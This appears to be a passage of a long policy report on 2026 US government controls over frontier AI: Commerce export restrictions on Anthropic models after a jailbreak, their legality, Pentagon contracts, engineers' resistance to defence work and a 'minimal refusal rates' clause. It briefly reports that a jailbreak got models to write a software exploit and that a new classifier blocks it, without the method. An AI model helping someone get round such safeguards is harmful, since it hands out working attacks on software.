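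Anthropic later ran the same tests on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could write the exploit, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic produced this evidence in its own defence, but anyone with Amazon's report could check it, and Commerce has published nothing to contradict it. If it is right, foreign spies could get everything the jailbreak gave them by downloading a Chinese model.

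Commerce eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports from the letter that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

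Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also made Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming work. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for the government's own research. Commerce had used a power over exports to get inspection and disclosure that the 2018 act would not have let it demand directly in this form.

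### Whether the controls were lawful

Three days after Lutnick's letter, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Mayer Brown raised more questions. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but the licence requirement applied to every foreign national.

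It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. When someone abroad sends a request to Fable, the model stays on its servers and sends back only an answer. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress in June, would have given Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

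An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog offered Anthropic another defence, the export rules' exception for widely disseminated software. This defence seems weaker because the millions of people who could use Fable could not obtain a copy of it. The exception fits an open-weight model much better.

On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, put twelve questions to Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had gone through the interagency and public notice process that Congress requires before controlling an emerging technology, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, answered part of this at a hearing in July. He testified that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters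 do not need one (S&P Global, 2026). That may be true of the letters in general, but it does not answer the question about emerging technologies, because Lutnick had also relied on the act's section on those technologies.

Kessler also insisted that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and named CAISI as the body that does such evaluations. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true if CAISI was judging the model's dangers in June and its safeguards later, but Commerce has not published an assessment that would confirm or rule this out.

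On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the directive. According to War on the Rocks, the company argued that no statute, including the emergency powers act, authorized it. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the government can argue that the case is moot. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which companies usually challenge federal agencies. A challenger must therefore argue that the department acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution, and cannot win merely by showing that it reasoned badly.

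The more ambitious constitutional argument rests on the First Amendment. Courts are very reluctant to let the government block speech in advance, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley*, a case about export controls on encryption, that computer source code is protected expression. On similar grounds, critics quoted in outofcontrol's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* called the Anthropic controls "a prior restraint on expression justified by speculative risk".

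But programmers write source code for one another to read, whereas a model's weights convey nothing to a human reader. The free-speech argument is stronger for a model's answers, which people read and use in their own writing. Even then, the government might win. In January 2025 the Supreme Court gave considerable weight to national security when it unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. But Congress had passed that law after long debate, and the justices might defer less to a private letter from one cabinet secretary.

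Due process may be the easier claim to win. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a Navy site. A federal appeals court held that the company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, even though national security was at stake. Anthropic had a letter without details and a spoken description of a jailbreak. A court that followed *Ralls* might have required Commerce to show Anthropic the Amazon report, but it would not necessarily have put Fable back online in the meantime.

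Anthropic did not test any of this in court in June. It negotiated, and had its models back in 18 days. A lawsuit could easily have taken longer, and Anthropic would have been suing the department that would decide on its next licence. In practice, this limits what courts can do in a market where a new model may be out of date within months.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While the controls on Anthropic were still in force, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. No statute or letter compelled OpenAI to agree.

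About 20 companies received the preview on 26 June. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it had shared names with the government and received feedback. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI stationed technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI objected in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that such a process "keeps the best tools" from users, including network defenders, and should not become the long-term default. It released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

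OpenAI described the end of the restriction as a green light, while a White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official's account is legally correct for GPT-5.6, but it is hard to reconcile with the previous month, when Commerce reversed Anthropic's decision about a release within three days.

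### Licensing in all but name

By late June, critics on both the left and right were calling this a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group on the right, says that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Fortune that the system was informal and had no consistent rules. The Center for American Progress, on the left, concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the steps do in combination: officials judge the model, help choose its first users and influence its release date. It worries that a president could let one party's campaign committee have a new model before an election and keep it from the other's.

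Classified criteria add to the pressure. hightechir's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* points out that a developer has to ask to find out whether the NSA considers its model dangerous. But the same piece says the framework could become irrelevant if nothing forces companies to take part. Kessler's testimony suggests this is less likely. Asked what would happen if the next developer did not come forward, Kessler said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

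Trump's June order authorises no mandatory licence, but it does not stop Commerce from requiring one under the 2018 act, as the department did ten days later. The administration's first reply is that the order disclaims licensing, and the White House official went beyond its wording by describing it as barring licensing. The disclaimer is good evidence of what Trump wanted people to expect on 2 June, but not of what the government can do.

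Defenders can also argue that the danger was real. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told the Associated Press that Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". A government that hears this from the manufacturer could reasonably take it seriously. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

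This reply justifies having a power to stop a release. It is a weaker justification for how Commerce used that power, because the evidence about Fable was thin and the ban also took Mythos away from defenders who were using it to repair their systems. Anthropic takes roughly this position. In its protest of 12 June, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statute, through a process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

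The last reply is that the companies cooperated, but a company's gratitude to an official who can shut off its main product is weak evidence of free consent. Sam Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and made many changes as a result, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Anthropic was polite about the government once its models were back. Some of this goodwill was surely sincere, since both companies had worked with federal testers for nearly two years.

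In June the government had something closer to an occasional veto than a licensing system. Under a licensing system, applicants know what to submit, how long a decision will take and how to appeal. An occasional veto is cheaper for the government to run but harder for developers to plan around, so they might well prefer licensing.

Later events have not shown the veto becoming routine. In September, OpenAI slowed the launch of GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's own "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, to add safety testing, and released it first to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributes the delay to OpenAI's own assessment. The events of June may have led OpenAI to restrict itself before anyone asked, or it may have been careful anyway.

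In November Commerce issued a public rule on remote access to chips that applies to everyone. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule affects data centres, among other businesses, by requiring a licence for advanced chips they will use to provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Commerce could write a similar rule for models if it could decide which capabilities concern it.

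### Stopping a release and making a company serve

Both episodes in June concerned the power to stop a release. Anthropic obeyed within an evening because switching off a model takes little work. If the government made a company build a model, adapt it for a classified network and keep it running, that would take months of effort from people who may not want to do it.

The law also helps the government less here. Export controls can forbid a company to share a model but cannot make it supply one. The Defense Production Act can probably compel a company to sell an existing service, though its power to compel the sale of a modified one is in doubt, as already described. Ordering a developer to train a new model to the government's specification would stretch the act further, and the developer could object that the order compelled speech.

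The closest precedent is a 2016 dispute between Apple and the FBI that the courts never resolved. A federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock a phone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting. Apple refused, arguing that the order exceeded the court's powers and compelled speech. While the dispute was pending, a different judge, in Brooklyn, rejected a similar request. The FBI then found another way into the San Bernardino phone and dropped the case.

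The government would need even clearer authority to take over the company. During the Korean War, President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he could not do so without authority from Congress, and the mills went back to their owners. A president who tried to seize a frontier developer's weights would face the same objection. Even if Congress authorized the seizure, the government would owe compensation under the Fifth Amendment. For a company worth more than a trillion dollars, the compensation alone would be a serious obstacle.

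Officials can use the power to stop a company's activities as leverage to get other things they want from it, as they did with Anthropic in June. The deemed-export rule adds to this leverage because it applies inside a laboratory. A letter barring foreign employees from an unreleased model could halt much of the work on it. The threat works best on a company that wants to sell widely and whose product the government does not need. If the Pentagon depends on a model, a ban that deprives its developer of revenue also delays the next version, which the Pentagon wants. None of these powers binds a company's employees. A priority order can require the company to serve the army first, but its engineers remain free to resign.

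## Why some firms, employees and universities hold back from defence work

Reluctance to do defence work can mean several things, and only some of them are moral objections. Engineers resigned from Google over a military contract in 2018, and more have done so in 2026. News coverage of these resignations has encouraged the belief that the technology industry does not want to work with the Pentagon.

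A company may refuse military work altogether. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. Other companies accept the work but limit how the military may use their products. Anthropic sold Claude to the Pentagon but would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

A company with no moral objection may still stay away because government contracts are slow and expensive to win. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it lacked some of the required government certifications. It also said it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new AI principles. Employees may also object to work their company wants to do. Some of Microsoft's staff asked it to withdraw from the same competition, but Microsoft stayed in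 and won the contract a year later.

The Pentagon can win over a company that dislikes its paperwork by simplifying it, but simpler paperwork would not persuade an engineer who doesn't want to help select targets.

### Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon pilot programme that used AI to detect and classify objects in drone footage. Google won an 18-month contract to work on it. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war", according to Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that dozens of employees resigned, while Aiken and colleagues mention only several resignations. Google announced that it would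 not renew the contract.

Google also published a set of AI principles in June 2018. It promised not to build weapons, or surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms, but said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. By the end of 2022 it was one of four companies sharing the contract that replaced JEDI.

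Google could afford to give up Maven because it made nearly all its money elsewhere. Large software companies generally earn most of their revenue outside defence, as Voss and Ryseff (2022) pointed out in *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley*.

The protest ended Google's part in Maven, but the project continued, and Palantir, a data-analysis company with no such objections, became its main software supplier. The employees got what their letter asked for, which was to keep Google out of the work, but the protest did not stop the military from using AI to find targets.

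### How the leading developers changed their policies

OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses on 10 January 2024, a change first noticed in The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024). It kept its prohibitions on developing weapons and injuring people. A spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said OpenAI was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the old wording left it unclear whether such work was allowed. OpenAI removed the whole phrase, although this explanation would justify only an exception for cybersecurity.

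In October 2024, OpenAI (2024) listed the national security work it might take on, including translation, logistics and research on reducing civilian harm. It barred anyone from using its technology to "harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons". Six weeks later it announced a partnership with Anduril, an arms maker, to improve defences against drones.

Anthropic's policy changed in smaller steps. In June 2024 it announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, though it kept its bans on weapons design and disinformation. In November it began offering Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir and Amazon's cloud service.

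Meta's terms for its open-weight Llama models prohibited military use, but the company later made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin. The prohibition had always been hard to enforce because anyone could download the models.

In February 2025 Google removed from its website its pledge limiting AI work on weapons and surveillance, according to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Google's post introducing the new principles, *Responsible AI*, does not mention the pledge. In it, Google describes a global competition for leadership in AI and argues that democracies should win it, with help from companies that share their values. Google still promised to respect international law and to take on work only where the likely benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

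Five months later the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the companies would develop AI agents for national security missions, though the Pentagon did not say which ones.

OpenAI and Google both justified their new policies by saying that democracies need to lead in AI. They may well have believed this, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because China had announced in 2017, before Google made its pledge, that it aimed to lead the world in AI. By 2025, the companies also had rivals who were selling to the Pentagon, a government that wanted them to sell, and enormous computing bills. A $200 million contract would cover very little of those bills, but it could lead to much larger contracts.

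### Companies that stay away because of the contracts

For a 2023 thesis comparing the Pentagon with commercial customers, Bowne surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms of various sizes and interviewed some of them. They generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer but were put off by its contracting process. They wanted contracts that were negotiable, quickly awarded, and flexible enough to let them change the product as they learned what worked. Traditional defence contracts fix the requirements in advance and impose rules that commercial companies don't encounter elsewhere.

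The cost of bidding alone can deter a small company. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed companies that generally avoided defence work. One said that a Pentagon proposal had taken 25 full-time employees a year to prepare, whereas three part-time employees had prepared a commercial proposal for a similar product in two months.

To do classified work, a company also needs a security clearance for its premises. It cannot apply for one by itself, because an agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor it. A newcomer may therefore need a customer before it can qualify for the work. Budgeting is also slow. The Pentagon starts planning its spending about two years before the money arrives, and by then an AI model chosen at the start is usually obsolete.

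These barriers do little to explain the behaviour of frontier developers. OpenAI and Google can hire as many contracting lawyers as they need, and Anthropic reached classified networks through Palantir and Amazon, which already had the clearances. The barriers are harder on smaller companies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) quotes the complaint that the buying system "locks them out", and reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has since ordered faster but riskier purchasing methods. If those methods work, reluctance caused by these barriers should decline even if nobody's views about war change.

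### What surveys of engineers found

Outsiders hear about engineers' opinions mainly from people who sign letters or resign. Surveys cover a broader group, but those on this subject have serious weaknesses.

Aiken and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), emailed about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies between March and May 2020. They received 160 responses, and 140 people said whether they felt positive, neutral or negative about working on an AI project funded by the Pentagon. About 38 per cent were positive, nearly 40 per cent were neutral and less than a quarter were negative.

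Participants' willingness to work on a Pentagon contract depended heavily on the project. Each participant considered one of several hypothetical contracts. Of those given a contract to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86 per cent were willing to work on it, compared with 42 per cent of those given one for augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers in combat. About 20 people saw each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the difference between humanitarian and battlefield work was statistically significant.

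In the same survey, bureaucracy and conscience appeared to deter different people. Participants with a negative view of Pentagon work overwhelmingly cited as a drawback their discomfort with how the military would use the technology. Those with a positive view more often worried about security clearances and underfunded projects.

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the government, ran a larger survey between December 2020 and April 2021. It asked software engineers at three large Silicon Valley companies, engineers at defence contractors, and graduates of leading computer science departments whether they were comfortable with particular military uses of AI, and received 1,178 responses. About a third of those at the Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between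 Pentagon, Silicon Valley*. CSET's comparison of the two surveys reports that 71 per cent of RAND's respondents objected to AI using lethal force without supervision. The engineers were overwhelmingly comfortable with protective and non-battlefield uses, such as disaster relief and auditing.

Very few people replied to either survey. CSET puts RAND's response rate at 1.1 per cent. For its own survey, CSET now reports 164 responses and a rate of 1.4 per cent, whereas the original paper reported 160 and four per cent. People who detest the military may have ignored the invitation, or may have been especially keen to answer it. The Defense Department paid for RAND's study, according to the data plan for *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*, and this could have discouraged some engineers from replying. Both surveys are reasonable evidence that opinion is divided and depends on how the technology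 would be used, but much weaker evidence of how many people hold each view. They also predate ChatGPT.

In a newer survey, *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) asked computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States how they felt about the military using their work. Of the 90 who had graduated or were in their final year, 48 per cent had no concern and 30 per cent were concerned or strongly concerned. Participants ranked pay first among their reasons for choosing a job and ethics last. Two-thirds of the 90 were in Canada, so the results may not describe American graduates well.

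The participants estimated that 17 per cent of people in their field shared the concern, but 30 per cent did. If employees also underestimate how many colleagues share their concern, some who would otherwise sign a letter may keep quiet because they expect to be almost alone.

### The protests of 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to cut off Anthropic unless it gave up its limits on military use of its AI. More than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting those limits, according to *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The letter warned that the Pentagon was trying to get from their employers what Anthropic had refused. Staff at Amazon and Microsoft also urged their companies to resist.

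OpenAI signed a contract that allowed "all lawful use". Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman admitted that the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Nolan later quoted Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, as saying that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use the company's models for some kinds of domestic surveillance. The employees probably deserve part of the credit for that, but a consumer boycott also gives executives a strong reason to change course.

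Google's employees achieved less. Nearly 600 signed a letter against a similar deal when news of it leaked in April, and the number later reached about 1,000. Google signed the deal anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the American military. Several thousand people had signed the Maven letter in 2018, and the company has roughly doubled in size since then, so a much smaller share of the workforce signed this time.

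A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's bargaining power and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. A current researcher said many colleagues had never heard of the contract. Google also had an excuse it lacked in 2018, since its competitors had accepted the same terms and Anthropic's treatment showed what could happen to a company that refused.

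Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the deal. His *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes appeals to senior colleagues, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The campaign failed despite having such senior sympathisers. Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director resigned in June.

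Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, also resigned in October, but Google kept its Pentagon contract. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stresses that she resigned over current military contracts, not speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. According to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), the BBC spoke to several other DeepMind workers who had recently left or were about to.

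### Universities

Many American universities accept Pentagon funding but restrict secret research. MIT does its classified research off campus, at Lincoln Laboratory. Stanford's rules exclude research that requires secrecy. These arrangements owe a lot to student protests during the Vietnam War, after which Stanford cut its ties with the Stanford Research Institute and MIT gave up the laboratory that had designed guidance systems for missiles.

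Universities also have a legal reason to insist on open publication. Under a directive President Reagan signed in 1985, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted wherever possible, and the export rules exempt research that scientists intend to publish. A professor who lets a sponsor veto papers can lose that exemption. The "deemed export" rule, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026, could then require a licence before a foreign student in the same laboratory could see the work.

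Classified AI research would be a serious problem for computer science departments, where students on temporary visas earn more than half of all doctorates. Security clearances are generally open only to US citizens, so a department that took on this research would have to exclude many of its students. Those who did take part might have no publications when they looked for jobs.

Pentagon money for open research raises fewer difficulties. A majority of the professionals in CSET's survey said they would be more willing to work on a Pentagon project if it funded only basic research. Some critics object that this distinction lets researchers avoid thinking about the military purposes a basic research grant can serve.

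Companies build nearly all frontier models, so university restrictions have little direct effect on the government's access to them. The restrictions have more effect on the supply of workers. A foreign graduate who joins a frontier developer can help train its next model but usually cannot help install it on a classified network.

### Whether companies should refuse some uses

One ethical argument for refusing defence work is that the models may be unreliable. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google was supplying general-purpose models that nobody had specifically trained or evaluated for surveillance or weapons. If a manufacturer knows its product's faults better than the customer does, it has good reason not to sell the product for work it may do badly, particularly when a mistake could kill someone. Human supervision helps, but people who review a machine's recommendations all day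 tend to start approving them automatically.

Better models would weaken the reliability argument but strengthen the objection to surveillance. Legal experts told Nolan that federal agencies may legally buy Americans' personal data from brokers and use AI to assemble it into a detailed picture of each person's life. Doing this by hand for a whole population would take far too many analysts. This practice is lawful now largely because it used to be impractical, so a company can reasonably want a stricter standard than the law.

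A common objection to refusing defence work is that somebody else will do it, as Palantir did with Maven. This objection is strong when several suppliers offer similar products, but weaker when one model is clearly better than the rest or when several developers refuse together, which is why the February letter appealed to employees of two rival companies at once. Refusal also has drawbacks. In 2020 Alexander Karp, Palantir's chief executive, argued that a country that sends people into danger has a duty to equip them properly.

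The democratic objection is that companies should not make these decisions. In the principles it published in July 2026, OpenAI argued that accountable institutions should decide how governments use AI, not "a small group of private actors". Voters cannot remove a chief executive as they can a president who misuses a weapon. Company policies also offer weak protection because they are easy to change. OpenAI changed its policy in 2024, and Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 by editing a web page.

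This is a good argument for Congress to write rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It is less persuasive as an argument that a company must sell whatever the Pentagon wants, because the government can buy elsewhere if one supplier declines. Only one leading developer refused in 2026. If three companies built the best models and all three refused the same use, their refusal would work much like a veto on national policy, and the democratic objection would be much stronger.

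The American public seems to side with the companies. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a poll of 1,976 adults, found that 53 per cent would let AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29 per cent would require them to give the military full access. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a plurality of 1,541 voters also supported the companies' right to set limits. These opinions may not be firm, because 56 per cent of ITIF's respondents had heard little or nothing about the Anthropic dispute. Only 14 per cent of ITIF's respondents trusted AI companies most on AI decisions, the same share as chose the military.

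### How much reluctance is left

No leading American developer now refuses military work outright. On 1 May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, for AI on classified networks (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Government records that The Intercept sued to obtain show close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Biddle, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026).

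The remaining limits have narrowed. In October 2024 OpenAI prohibited the use of its models to harm people. The principles it released with *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) allow offensive military operations and some help with targeting, provided that people exercise "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force. This standard does not require a human decision on every action the system takes. OpenAI still prohibits mass domestic surveillance and uses that evade the law.

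Some engineers will continue to avoid military projects or leave, and a developer could suffer if enough of its best researchers did so at once. The departures from DeepMind have not reached that point, or at least have not changed Google's policy. The Pentagon's main obstacle in 2026 was Anthropic, which had been among the first companies to put a frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks and objected to two possible uses of the model there.

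## Military contracts and the dispute over Anthropic's limits

The Pentagon gets access to frontier models mostly through paid contracts, which specify which models it receives, which networks they run on, what its staff may do with them, and how much help the developer's engineers will give. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed such contracts in July 2025. Eight months later, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its two limits on military use of Claude. Two federal courts have since issued conflicting rulings on whether the declaration was lawful.

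### What the 2025 agreements bought

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract records, many of them heavily redacted. According to Biddle, the four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". They also agreed to tell the Pentagon how their newest models performed and where they expected the technology to go, and could in return receive briefings on military missions and threats. Google was to brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI. All four would forecast the risks of models they had not yet built, so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise".

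The Pentagon gets this disclosure by paying for it. On paper, it goes further than CAISI's testing agreements, because testers can only examine models that already exist. Its value depends on how candid the companies are. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Biddle that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. A developer hoping for a larger contract also has an obvious reason to describe its next model as indispensable to the Pentagon.

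The best public account of how the military receives a model comes from the litigation over Claude. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Rita Lin, a federal district judge in San Francisco, set out mostly undisputed facts. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance for its facilities, which took 18 months of vetting. It hands over a finished model, which the department and its cloud providers then test. After that, Anthropic cannot see what users ask the model, change the model, or switch it off. To improve Claude, it has to train a new version, which goes through the tests again.

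The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but only by contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two limits and could not directly see whether the military was respecting them.

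### The demand for any lawful use

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" for both the department and its contractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two.

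Anthropic had a different reason for keeping each limit. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, according to Lin's order, it argued that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended. The surveillance objection is harder for a government to accept from a supplier because it is a disagreement with the law rather than a warning about the product.

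From December to March, Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders proposed on 4 December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. The proposal damaged the talks. Anthropic probably meant it as a concession, but Michael described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and a military commander would understandably not want to make that call.

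The other episode followed the 3 January operation in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its own technology's role. Michael wrote that this "raised material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeal court's opinion by the news site Bot Mutiny. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Lin noted that the government's records did not show what the executive had asked, or why, and that Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

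On 24 February Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, whose January memorandum had made the term compulsory. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted.

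### The ban on Anthropic

On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments that already relied on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on X. He also forbade anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would have forced Amazon to choose between its military contracts and a company in which it was a major investor.

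Hegseth's formal determination of 3 March was narrower and excluded Anthropic from contracts and subcontracts involving national security systems. It rested on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Michael wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, when it began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and when its executive questioned the operation abroad. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

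That week the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department's components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Civilian agencies had already begun removing them. The Treasury, the State Department and the health department dropped Claude within days, and the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

### OpenAI's contract and "minimal refusal rates"

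OpenAI reportedly finalised its own agreement for classified networks on the day of the ban. An amendment dated the same day, which Biddle obtained, lets OpenAI place engineers inside the military to help staff install and use its system. The engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run operations in each region. Anthropic said its role with Claude Gov had ended when it delivered the model. An arrangement like OpenAI's gives the Pentagon more help and the developer a much better idea of what the military is doing with its product.

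The amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. None of the records released for Google or xAI contains such a section. But The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified contracts, so the difference may only reflect which documents the government has released.

Another of the OpenAI records, a version of the contract labelled "P00003", called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would turn down as few of the military's requests as possible. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) also found a document, signed by both sides on 6 February, which indicated that OpenAI had accepted an expanded version, P00003. OpenAI's spokesman said that the Pentagon had proposed the "minimal refusal rates" clause in a draft, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that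 the signed contract does not include it.

The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI's explanation could still be right, since two drafts can easily have the same version number, but even under that explanation the Pentagon asked for the clause.

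The request matters because an "any lawful use" term removes the developer's contractual right to object, but a model may still refuse tasks because of how its developer trained it. To get a model that rarely refuses, the Pentagon needs some influence over training. It would then be directing development, which goes well beyond using an existing product.

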